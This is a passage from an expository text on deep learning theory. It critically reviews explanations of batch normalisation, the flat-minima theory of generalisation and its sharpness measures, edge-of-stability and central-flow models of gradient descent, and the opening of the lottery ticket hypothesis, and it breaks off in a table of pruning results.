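Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, describe a related effect in networks with ReLU and similar activation functions. Early in training, gradient descent tends to push the weights below zero, even when the training data are random numbers. This makes more of the sums negative, which reinforces the push. In most of the networks they tested, 60% to 80% of the sums were negative, but in a residual network with batch normalisation and ReLU, 44% were. They infer that subtracting the mean suppresses the drift. Their main comparison omits residual networks without batch normalisation,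 so some of the difference may come from the architecture.

Shvetsov and colleagues do not claim that this explains the speed of training, and some of their other evidence suggests that it doesn't. Performance hardly changed until about 70% of the activations were zero. They also note that most open language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, which rescales activations without subtracting the mean. If the mean were the main problem in every architecture, these models should train badly.

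### The first explanation in recent teaching texts

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) still teaches the 2015 explanation without a caveat. It says that the distribution of activations keeps shifting, so later layers are "constantly chasing a moving target". Batch normalisation, it says, keeps the distribution stable, which allows higher learning rates. According to the preface, an AI model wrote the book from online course notes that were also AI-written, so the passage may not reflect Birchfield's considered view.

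In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) tells undergraduates that engineers use batch normalisation "to resolve the problem of internal covariate shift". A footnote adds that the reason it helps is still debated, and mentions the smoothness account. *Machine Learning* (2025) gives only the shift explanation, with the hedge that the shift "may cause negative effects". *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) introduces batch normalisation as the standardisation familiar from regression, applied to every layer. It suggests using the method when a network has more than about ten layers or when the input distribution shifts substantially during training.

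## Flat minima: testing a correlation across thousands of networks

The smoothness account of batch normalisation concerns the loss along the path training takes, while an older theory concerns where that path ends. Training usually stops near a minimum, a setting of the weights where the loss is lower than at nearby settings. According to the theory, a network generalises better if its minimum is flat rather than sharp, meaning that small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss.

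Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a link between flat minima and generalisation in the 1990s. They argued that weights at a flat minimum need fewer digits, because rounding them does little harm, and that models with shorter descriptions tend to generalise better. The theory became popular again in 2016, and researchers have since tested it on more than 10,000 networks.

### Ways to measure sharpness

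With a single weight, the natural measure of sharpness is the curvature of the loss, which is its second derivative. If the curvature at a minimum is $c$, moving the weight by a small distance $d$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$. With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, with a row and a column for each weight. To compare networks, researchers need to reduce this matrix to a single number, and they do not all use the same method, as with estimates of mutual information.

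| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | Curvature in the steepest direction |
| Trace of the Hessian | Sum of the curvatures for all the weights |
| Volume | Size of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays below a chosen level |
| Worst-case rise | Largest increase in loss within a chosen distance |
| Average rise | Mean increase in loss after random changes of a chosen size |

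### Large batches and sharp minima

Large batches let many chips share the work of each training step, but engineers had noticed that the resulting networks often did worse on new data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues blamed sharp minima. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches containing 10% of the training data. They used five sets of starting weights for each and trained until the loss stopped improving.

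Calculating the Hessian would have cost too much, so they searched for the worst-case rise in the loss $L$ near the final weights $w$:

$$\frac{\max_y L(w+y)-L(w)}{1+L(w)}\times 100$$

The search could change each weight $w_i$ by up to $\varepsilon(|w_i|+1)$, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.001 for the results below. If the loss started near zero, a score of 100 means that some change within these limits raised it by about 1. (CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

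| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
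| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

All six networks were sharper and less accurate on test data when trained with large batches. Their average training accuracy was at least 98%, so the large-batch networks had learned the training data. However, the increase in sharpness poorly predicted the loss of accuracy. The MNIST network became 167 times sharper and lost 0.2 percentage points, while the deep CIFAR-100 network became 33 times sharper and lost 5.3 points.

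Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima but not out of flat ones. To explore this, they trained a network with small batches for 100 epochs, saved the weights after each epoch, and then continued training from each saved point with large batches. Runs that started from early points ended at sharp minima with poor accuracy, while those that started later ended at flatter minima with better accuracy. This fits their proposal, although small-batch training changes the weights in many other ways too.

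Another experiment by Keskar and colleagues counts against the claim that sharpness causes poor generalisation. They trained the four image networks on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted pictures, a technique called data augmentation. The large-batch networks were then about as accurate as the small-batch ones, slightly better in two cases and slightly worse in the other two. But the large-batch networks' sharpness scores still ranged from 104 to 469, while the small-batch scores were reported to be similar to those without augmentation. A large difference in sharpness therefore remained after the difference in accuracy had mostly disappeared.

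Another, simpler possible cause is the small number of training steps. A network that uses 10% of the data at each step takes only ten steps per epoch, while one with batches of 256 takes about 200 on CIFAR-10. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes a study that attributed the loss of accuracy to the small number of steps and eliminated the loss by adjusting that number. The survey also reports that ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 images lost no accuracy when the learning rate was raised in proportion to the batch size after a gradual warm-up. But the gap cannot be due simply to stopping training early, because *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that it seemed to remain even when training continued until the loss stopped improving.

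### Multiplying one weight by 10

Six months after the large-batch study appeared, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that anyone can make a minimum sharper without changing what the network does. A network with two weights is enough to see how. It predicts ripeness from yellowness alone, using one hidden ReLU neuron with weight $w_1$ and an output weight $w_2$. Suppose the only training banana has a yellowness of 1 and a label of 1. While both weights are positive, the loss is

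$$L = (w_1w_2-1)^2$$

The loss is zero when both weights are 1. If we multiply $w_1$ by 10 and divide $w_2$ by 10, the hidden neuron's output becomes ten times as large, but the smaller output weight cancels the increase. The network gives the same answer as before for every possible banana, so it generalises exactly as well.

| | $w_1=1$, $w_2=1$ | $w_1=10$, $w_2=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature for $w_1$, which is $2w_2^2$ | 2 | 0.02 |
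| Curvature for $w_2$, which is $2w_1^2$ | 2 | 200 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 4 | 200.02 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to $w_2$ | 0.01 | 1 |

The curvature has grown 100-fold for $w_2$ and shrunk 100-fold for $w_1$. With a factor of 1,000 instead of 10, each would change a million-fold. Dinh and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue and the trace arbitrarily large, and that in deep networks it can increase many eigenvalues at once.

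The worst-case rise fails too. If $w_1$ is so small that zero lies within the permitted distance, the search can set it to zero, and the network then outputs 0 for every banana. Volume has the opposite problem of rating every minimum in a ReLU network as equally flat, because the rescaled versions of each minimum form an endless valley with infinite volume.

This refutes the claim that sharpness, by these measures, determines how well a network generalises. Saxe and colleagues made the same kind of argument against compression, using weights of 3 and 1 that gave the same output as weights of 1 and 3. But Dinh and colleagues altered the weights after training, and ordinary training may never reach such lopsided settings. The flatter minima that it does reach may still generalise better than the sharper ones, and Dinh and colleagues accept that experiments had found this.

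One of the measures Keskar and colleagues used was the worst-case rise within 100 random directions. Dinh and colleagues also found no way to make it fail in ordinary ReLU networks, and all six large-batch networks were sharper by that measure too. It does fail under weight normalisation, which separates the length of a weight vector from its direction. Dinh and colleagues expected batch normalisation to behave similarly, and Keskar and colleagues had used it in all six networks.

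### How a learning rate can create the correlation

In the large-batch experiments, batch size could have affected sharpness and accuracy separately. The learning rate can also do this, because a high learning rate tends to keep sharpness low during training and may improve generalisation for an unrelated reason. The invented results below illustrate this possibility. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, so a smaller gap is better.

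| Learning rate | Width of layers | Sharpness | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Narrow | 180 | 11 points |
| 0.01 | Wide | 200 | 10 points |
| 0.1 | Narrow | 18 | 6 points |
| 0.1 | Wide | 20 | 5 points |

Kendall's rank correlation is the share of all network pairs in which the sharper network has the larger generalisation gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller one. Here four pairs out of six fit the theory and two do not, which gives 0.33. But the four that fit all compare networks trained at different learning rates. In the two pairs that share a learning rate, the sharper network generalises better.

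Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) designed the study in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* to catch such cases. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. They trained every network to the same loss so that differences in fit to the training data would not distort the comparison. They then calculated 40 measures that might predict the gap. Small image networks make a study of this size practical. At the speed of Jordan's classifier, 10,000 runs would take one chip about nine hours.

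For each of the seven settings, Jiang and colleagues calculated the correlation only among networks that were alike in the other six, and then averaged the results. In the invented example, the correlation is +1 when only the learning rate changes and −1 when only the width changes, so the average is zero. An imaginary measure that reflects a network's depth and is otherwise random would score 0.362 on the ordinary correlation but only 0.11 on their average.

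Measures based on sharpness, including the one from the large-batch study, did best overall. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some had a correlation opposite to the one predicted. These results are much better evidence for a correlation than results from six networks that differed only in batch size.

Varying one setting at a time does not rule out a third factor. If only the learning rate changes, it can cause the changes in both sharpness and the gap. Jiang and colleagues recognised this and called their score only a "small step" towards finding causes. They added a statistical test of whether a measure and the gap remain related after accounting for the settings.

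### The worst case instead of the average

An average can hide a setting in which a measure always fails, so Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues judged each measure by its worst result (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). They trained thousands of networks on the same two data sets, varying width, depth, learning rate and the amount of training data. They then used 24 measures to predict which network had the larger generalization gap in more than 1.6 million pairs.

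In the worst case, no measure did better than a coin flip. For each measure, there was at least one change of settings where it always pointed to the wrong network. Sharpness in the invented table would also fail this test, because it is wrong every time the width changes.

Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data. All of them had problems with changes in width and depth, although some measures related to flatness, based on how well a network tolerates random changes to its weights, worked in many of the cases. Measures based on the size of the weights did best for changes in learning rate.

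A worst-case standard is strict, so a measure that fails it may still be useful. Dziugaite and colleagues use the result to find where each theory fails. But flatness was supposed to be a general explanation of generalisation, and such an explanation should not be consistently wrong about the effect of a change as ordinary as widening a layer.

They also use the support vector machine to show how the rescaling argument and the correlation can both be right. This classifier draws a straight boundary between two classes, as far as possible from the nearest examples. The length of its weight vector gives an upper limit on its error, and this limit can be informative for machines trained in the usual way. Doubling all the weights after training doubles the length but doesn't change the machine's answers. The length reflects how easy the data were to separate and doesn't itself affect the error.

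### Measures that rescaling cannot change

Researchers responded to Dinh and colleagues by looking for measures that give the same value for equivalent networks. One approach is to multiply each curvature by the square of its weight. For $w_1$ in the two-weight network, this gives 1² × 2 = 2 before rescaling and 10² × 0.02 = 2 after. A measure called relative flatness applies this idea to the weights of one layer. The Fisher–Rao norm instead multiplies each weight by the slope of the loss for that weight. Rescaling multiplies $w_1$ by 10 and divides its slope by 10, so their product stays the same.

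In June 2026, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, proposed dividing the Hessian $H$ by the Fisher information matrix $G$, which records how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to changes in the weights:

$$S_R = \mathrm{tr}(G^{-1}H)$$

Rescaling changes $G$ and $H$ by matching factors, which cancel. But the number of entries in $G$ is the square of the number of weights, so Ahmed and colleagues kept only its diagonal and added a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. They state that the invariance holds for the exact quantity but not for this estimate, which they used in all their experiments. Rescaling a network without changing its function still changed the estimate, though less than it changed ordinary sharpness.

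The exact quantity has a problem too, because $S_R$ is undefined for the ReLU networks that started the argument. Dinh and colleagues had already pointed out that rescaling creates directions in which the weights change but the network's behaviour does not. A matrix that measures changes in behaviour therefore has no inverse, but the proof by Ahmed and colleagues assumes that it has one.

The experiments by Ahmed and colleagues add little evidence that their new measure is better. On MNIST, it was about 500 times the trace of the Hessian at every batch size, so it could predict hardly anything that the trace did not. On CIFAR-10, they trained one network at each of four learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. As the learning rate increased, the new measure fell steadily from about 1.18 million to 95,000, while accuracy rose from 71.7% to 80.7% and then dropped to 60.9%, so the flattest network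 was the least accurate. They attribute this to unstable training at the highest learning rate, which is plausible, but it means that readers need to know how training went before interpreting the sharpness.

They also offer an upper bound on the generalisation gap as proof that flatter minima generalise better. But in the published formula, the bound falls as sharpness rises, which is the opposite of what they say it shows.

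### Training for flatness

Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in 2021 to reduce sharpness directly. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This takes about twice as much computation as SGD, but it often improves accuracy.

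The success of SAM has helped keep the theory popular. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EFlat-LoRA*, adapted SAM to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes language models with less computation by training two small matrices whose product is added to the original weights. On a standard set of language tests, their method scored 1.0% higher on average than ordinary LoRA. They take such results to confirm that generalisation in LoRA is closely related to sharpness. But better accuracy shows only that the method works, and it could work for some reason other than reducing sharpness.

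Rescaling also affects SAM, because SAM searches within a fixed distance of the current weights. In *Monge SAM*, Jacobsen and Arvanitidis (2025) present a version that they describe as unaffected by rescaling. Near a minimum, though, its uphill step is almost identical to SAM's. In their demonstration, which uses the same loss as the two-weight network, it moves along the valley to the flattest minimum. If it were unaffected by rescaling, it would treat all the minima along the valley as equally flat.

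Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, tested whether SAM and other common techniques lead to flatter minima. They trained each network with ten seeds, using the same starting weights and data order for every technique. The table shows the averages for ResNet-18, a residual network, on CIFAR-10. Higher values in the last two columns mean a sharper minimum, despite the name "relative flatness".

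| Training method | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The ordinary networks were the flattest and the least accurate on test data, and the most accurate networks were the sharpest. Some of this may come from how closely each network fitted its training data, because both sharpness measures approach zero as a network becomes certain of the right answer for every training example. The ordinary networks reached 100% training accuracy, while those with both augmentation and SAM reached about 98%. Jiang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by stopping training at a fixed loss, but Mason-Williams and colleagues gave every method the same number of epochs. The comparison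 between SAM alone and ordinary training is less affected, since both reached 100% training accuracy, and SAM still gave sharper minima.

The pattern did not hold in every case. On TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset with more classes, SAM alone gave slightly flatter minima and better accuracy. On CIFAR-10, SAM with a very short uphill step did the same, while a very long step gave a high Fisher–Rao norm and an accuracy of only 62.9%.

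Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects how complicated a function the network has to learn. In a small experiment, they trained networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap shrank. Sharpness also rose when they gave some points random labels, but in that case test accuracy generally fell. A sharp minimum can therefore mean that a network has memorised noise, or that it has correctly learned a boundary with little room on either side.

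Mason-Williams and colleagues also found a real example of Simpson's paradox, the pattern in the invented table. Among networks trained without augmentation, weight decay or SAM, flatter minima went with smaller generalisation gaps. This correlation was absent among networks trained with augmentation and SAM. A study that pooled different kinds of network could therefore report a trend that does not hold within each kind. They leave the question of cause unresolved.

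A more direct test would add a penalty on sharpness to the loss and keep everything else the same. Jiang and colleagues considered this kind of experiment for all their measures and explained why it might be inconclusive. The penalty could make training harder, so a bad result would not count against the theory. If the penalty made no difference, ordinary training might already limit sharpness, and nobody knows how to switch that effect off.

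## The edge of stability: a theory that predicts numbers

Full-batch gradient descent usually limits sharpness to 2 divided by the learning rate, which can be calculated before training. Sharpness here always means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Jiang and colleagues suspected that ordinary training also limits sharpness. The result concerns how training proceeds and holds whether or not flat minima generalise better.

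### Where the number comes from

In the worked example with one banana, the output weight $w$ had the loss $(2w-1)^2$, which is lowest at $w = 0.5$ and has a curvature of 8 everywhere. The slope is the curvature times the distance from the minimum. If the distance is $e$, the curvature $\lambda$ and the learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes the distance to

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \eta\lambda e_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,e_t$$

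A learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the distance by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 at every step, so the weight soon reaches the minimum. A learning rate of 0.3 multiplies it by −1.4. The weight jumps across the minimum and lands further away than it started, and after ten steps a distance of 0.2 has become 5.8. The boundary lies where the multiplier is −1, which happens when

$$\lambda = \frac{2}{\eta}$$

With many weights and a quadratic loss, the same rule applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Suppose the eigenvalues are 20 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the distances from the minimum along the two eigenvectors by −0.8 and 0.91, so both shrink. With a learning rate of 0.11, the factors are −1.2 and 0.89, so the run diverges along the steep direction even though the other distance still shrinks.

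The loss of a neural network is approximately quadratic near any given setting of the weights. Textbook theory therefore predicts that gradient descent will work only while the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$. Standard proofs show that the loss falls at every step if this condition holds.

### What real networks do

Jeremy Cohen and four colleagues compared this expectation with real training runs in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons each, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01, for which the threshold is 200. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 200. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, as the quadratic picture predicts. About 215 steps later, the jumps were large enough to make the loss spike.

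The run would have diverged on a quadratic loss. Instead, the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training, while the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over long ones. Cohen's team named this regime the edge of stability.

They also trained the network with a threshold of 200 and, after 6,000 steps, cut the learning rate to raise the threshold to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only when the network was back at the edge of stability. So the learning rate had been limiting the sharpness, and 200 was not simply the network's natural value.

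Momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to each new one. It provided a second check of the quadratic theory, which predicts a different threshold for each kind of momentum.

| Method | Threshold | Value for $\eta = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $2/\eta$ | 200 |
| Polyak momentum | $(2+2\beta)/\eta$ | 380 |
| Nesterov momentum | $(2+2\beta)/((1+2\beta)\eta)$ | 136 |

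At several strengths of each kind of momentum, the sharpness rose to the value in the formula and levelled off.

The pattern held in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with various activation functions, whether trained with squared error or with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It also held for deep linear networks, a transformer trained on WikiText-2 (a set of Wikipedia articles), and three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. In one of those image networks, a VGG with batch normalisation, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,228 when Cohen's team followed the path that infinitely small steps would take. Staying below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. A learning rate of 0.16, with a threshold of only 12.5, completed training in 329 steps.

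There were exceptions. In wide or shallow networks, or on easy data, the sharpness may rise so little that it never reaches the threshold. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness often drops near the end of training, as the network becomes confident. In some ReLU networks, it levelled off slightly before reaching the threshold. With batch normalisation and very small steps, it sometimes matched the threshold only when measured at points between successive steps.

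A group led by Stanisław Jastrzębski had in effect conjectured this finding in 2020, before it was tested. The group had run only SGD, where the rule does not hold in this form.

### From an oscillation to a smooth path

The 2021 experiments did not explain why training does not diverge. Alex Damian and two colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023. Their explanation treats the weights as bouncing between the walls of a valley that narrows as it descends. Each wall pushes the weights mostly across the valley, but also slightly back towards the wider part, where the walls are less steep. Successive pushes across the valley cancel, while the pushes towards the wider part add up. Bouncing therefore lowers the sharpness, and larger bounces lower it more.

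Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this into a method for calculating where the weights go. They write the current weights as an average position $\bar w$ plus a displacement $x$ along the steepest direction $u$. If $S$ is the sharpness and $\nabla S$ the direction in which it rises fastest, the gradient at the current weights is approximately

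$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + xS\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S$$

The first step is to average this over many bounces. The displacement is positive about as often as it is negative, so the middle term disappears. The last term survives because $x^2$ is never negative. If $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$, the average position moves along the path

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

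This is ordinary descent with a penalty on sharpness, and larger oscillations make the penalty stronger.

The second step is to find $\sigma^2$. Suppose that going downhill would by itself raise the sharpness by 0.3 per step, and that an oscillation with $\sigma^2 = 0.0001$ would lower it by 0.1. Then only $\sigma^2 = 0.0003$ holds the sharpness at the threshold. In general the balance requires

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle \nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}$$

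where the numerator measures how strongly going downhill raises the sharpness.

Putting this value into the equation for the path gives the central flow, a smooth curve with no bouncing. While the sharpness is below the threshold, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the central flow is the same as gradient flow, the path of infinitely small steps. At the threshold, the curve continues downhill without the part of the movement that would raise the sharpness further. When several eigenvalues reach the threshold, a matrix replaces $\sigma^2$, and the same reasoning still determines it uniquely.

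The loss along this curve never rises, which explains how a run can make steady progress while its own loss fluctuates. The run is on the valley walls, where the loss is higher than on the floor by an average of $\sigma^2/\eta$. In the example, where the learning rate is 0.01, this difference is 0.03.

### Comparing the path with the run

Cohen and colleagues started each central flow from the same weights as a real training run and tracked both. The six architectures were a convolutional network, a residual network, a vision transformer for images, an LSTM (an older sequence model), an ordinary transformer, and Mamba (a newer sequence model). The image networks trained on part of CIFAR-10, and the others learned to sort short sequences.

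In the vision transformer, the sharpness reached the threshold at about step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue followed at about step 3,600. The real weights stayed close to the central flow throughout but kept moving further from gradient flow. The calculated $\sigma^2$ also matched the measured size of the oscillations. Later in the run, when three eigenvalues were at the threshold, it matched in all three directions, although the individual bounces looked erratic.

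The method also works for RMSProp, an adaptive optimiser that is Adam without momentum. RMSProp divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. The sharpness, once adjusted for these step sizes, settles at 2. In a simplified version with one step size for all the weights, the oscillations keep that step size, on average, at the largest value that is still stable. Nobody designed the optimiser to do this, and it never calculates the sharpness.

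Cohen and colleagues then removed the sharpness penalty from the flow but kept its rule for step sizes. The altered flow was faster at first but slower later, because it entered sharper regions where only small steps are stable. This supports their claim that RMSProp trains quickly partly because it lowers the sharpness. The evidence is indirect because they altered a model of the optimiser, and the same change would be hard to make to the optimiser itself.

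This is a harder test than matching the shape of a loss curve, because most loss curves fall quickly and then slowly, and many formulas with two or three adjustable constants would fit one. The central flow has no adjustable constants. The starting weights, the loss function and the optimiser's settings determine its predictions for the later position of every weight, the size of the oscillations and the average loss. Errors also accumulate, so a flow that was slightly wrong at each step would end up far from the real weights. Both sides of a dispute about the central flow could compute the same eigenvalue and compare it with the same number, whereas in the information bottleneck dispute each side could blame the other's estimator.

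The evidence for the central flow is its agreement with the path and the oscillations seen in experiments. Its agreement at $2/\eta$ doesn't count as evidence, because Cohen and colleagues took that fact from experiments and built it into the theory. Simon and colleagues, who include Jeremy Cohen, list the edge of stability among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, and ask that assumptions borrowed from experiments eventually be derived from first principles. The steady rise in sharpness before the threshold has no accepted explanation either. The central flow describes what happens when the sharpness rises, regardless of the cause.

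### Where the flows and the runs part

Cohen and colleagues report that higher learning rates always made the match worse. At very high rates, a real run sometimes diverged partway through training, which the flow never does. The match also worsened as they gradually changed a network's activation function from a smooth one to ReLU. It was worse for cross-entropy than for squared error, and they could not explain why.

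The central flow also smooths over the moment when a run reaches the edge. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, published in June, shows that the real sharpness overshoots the threshold there and swings around it, less and less each time. The central flow cannot show this because it holds the sharpness exactly at the threshold. Marion's alternative gives the size of the oscillation its own equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \left(S - \frac{2}{\eta}\right)x$$

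The oscillation grows when the sharpness is above the threshold and shrinks when it is below. Because this growth takes time, the sharpness overshoots the threshold before the oscillation is large enough to bring it back down. The threshold is therefore a result of the model rather than an assumption.

In Marion's comparison, which used a convolutional network and 1,000 images, Edge Flow reproduced the overshoot and the swings, but not their exact timing. Once several eigenvalues had reached $2/\eta$, the real sharpness settled somewhat above that value, and Edge Flow's sharpness settled above it by less. Over the whole run, the two flows stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent, so they probably share some error.

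Marion also used the model to study the loss spike that often comes with the overshoot. In a small network trained on 400 pictures, calculating Edge Flow with steps one-eighth as long removed the spike, and the sharpness still stabilised. Starting from a larger oscillation also shrank the spike and the overshoot. Marion suggests that adding a little noise along the steepest direction could therefore make large training runs more stable. The experiments changed the simulated flow, so the suggestion still needs to be tested on real training.

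In November 2026, Regis and Chewi's *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* explained how such models fit together. Their rod flow treats two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod, and follows the rod's midpoint and length. As in Edge Flow, the sharpness and the oscillation rise and fall in cycles, one following the other. Averaged over a cycle, the sharpness equals $2/\eta$ and the squared oscillation equals the $\sigma^2$ of the central flow. This partly justifies what Cohen and colleagues had assumed.

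Regis and Chewi compared five flows with gradient descent on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with 30,000 to 157,000 weights each. They trained each network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Every flow stayed more than ten times closer to the gradient descent run than gradient flow did. Rod flow was the most accurate on the first two networks, by a factor of three to four, and the central flow was slightly more accurate on the transformer.

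In a longer run, the error grew about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold, then about doubled when a third did. The flows were still more than ten times closer than gradient flow, but networks can have many eigenvalues at the edge, and we cannot tell from these results how the error grows beyond three. The main comparisons were also short, beginning at most 1,000 steps before the edge and ending at most 3,000 steps after it.

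They also tested Adam with its usual settings. The theory puts the threshold at $38/\eta$, ten times the value for Polyak momentum with $\beta = 0.9$, because Adam gives each new gradient a weight of only 0.1. The sharpness, adjusted for Adam's step sizes, stayed within a few percent of this threshold in all three networks. The flows' match to the weights was less impressive. They stayed about six times closer to the weights than the simple flow did on the convolutional network, and twenty to thirty times closer on the other two. Regis and Chewi have not proved that either flow must stay near the training run.

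### Random batches and language models

All these flows describe full-batch training. Under SGD the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, and nobody can predict its level from the learning rate alone, partly because batch size affects it too.

Andreyev and Beneventano argue in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) that $2/\eta$ still matters under SGD but applies to batch sharpness, the typical curvature of a batch's own loss in the direction of that batch's gradient. Suppose there are two training examples. The first gives a loss with a curvature of 300 for one weight and zero for another, and the second does the reverse. The average loss then has a curvature of 150 for each weight, which is below the threshold of 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. At that learning rate, full-batch gradient descent multiplies each weight's distance from the minimum by −0.5 at every step and converges.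 If SGD uses one random example per step, the curvature in the direction of the gradient is always 300, so each step doubles one of the two distances and SGD diverges.

Andreyev and Beneventano prove that SGD is unstable in this way once batch sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$ by a small margin. Below that level, sharpness can continue to rise.

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) measures batch sharpness and ordinary sharpness for batches of 100, 500 and 2,000 examples, with a threshold of 200. With batches of 100, batch sharpness reached about 183, and ordinary sharpness settled at about 200, compared with 208 under full-batch training. The paper presents this as confirmation that batch sharpness approaches the threshold. But ordinary sharpness was closer to 200, so this run cannot show which of the two the threshold governs. A better test would use batches small enough to separate them clearly.

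Nobody has yet extended the central flow to SGD. Cohen and colleagues are not sure this is possible, because random batches may leave no single smooth path for the weights to oscillate around. They suggest that a flow might still predict the loss curve, even if it could not predict the weights.

There is less evidence for language models. The WikiText-2 transformer reached the edge in 2021, but with full-batch training. Cohen and colleagues say that other researchers have seen the same behaviour on ImageNet and on WMT, a standard set of translation tasks, with no noticeable difference from small experiments. They expect central flows to hold at that scale too, but had too little compute to check, since the calculation needs third derivatives and repeated estimates of the steepest directions. They tested sequence models only on sorting short lists. Real language models are trained on random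 batches, so the full-batch flows do not apply to them directly. They also use cross-entropy loss, for which the central flow was less accurate. At its coarsest setting, Edge Flow needs only about three times as much computation as gradient descent, so a full-batch test on a small language model should be feasible.

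## Lottery tickets: a claim that changed when tried on larger networks

The central flow predicts where training leads from given starting weights, while the lottery ticket hypothesis is about the starting weights themselves. It proposes that a large network contains a small part that could have learned the task alone, provided it kept its original starting weights. The claim held in small image networks but failed in larger ones, and its proposers then changed it.

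### Train, prune, reset, retrain

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights permanently to zero. Engineers had long known that they could prune more than 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy. But a network that started out pruned, with new random weights, usually learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, suspected that the new random weights were the problem. They tested this with a simple procedure:

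1. Give the network random starting weights, $W_0$, and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Prune the weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in $W_0$.
5. Train the pruned network.

In the banana network, training moved one output weight from 0.3 to 0.46. If that weight survived pruning, it would go back to 0.3.

A mask $m$ defines the subnetwork, with a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight pruned. The subnetwork starts training from $m \odot W_0$, which is each initial weight multiplied by its mask entry. The hypothesis is that every large network with random weights has a mask with few 1s whose subnetwork reaches at least the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

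They usually repeated the procedure, pruning about 20% of the remaining weights in each round. Seven rounds leave 21% of the weights, and fifteen leave 3.5%. The table shows how far they could prune each network before it did worse than the original.

| Network | Data | Weights | Smallest share that matched | Special settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (fully connected) | MNIST | 266,000 | 3.6% | None |
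| Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6 | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 to 4.3 million | About 2% | None |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 271,000 | 11.8% | Lower learning rate, warmup |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 1.5% | Warmup |

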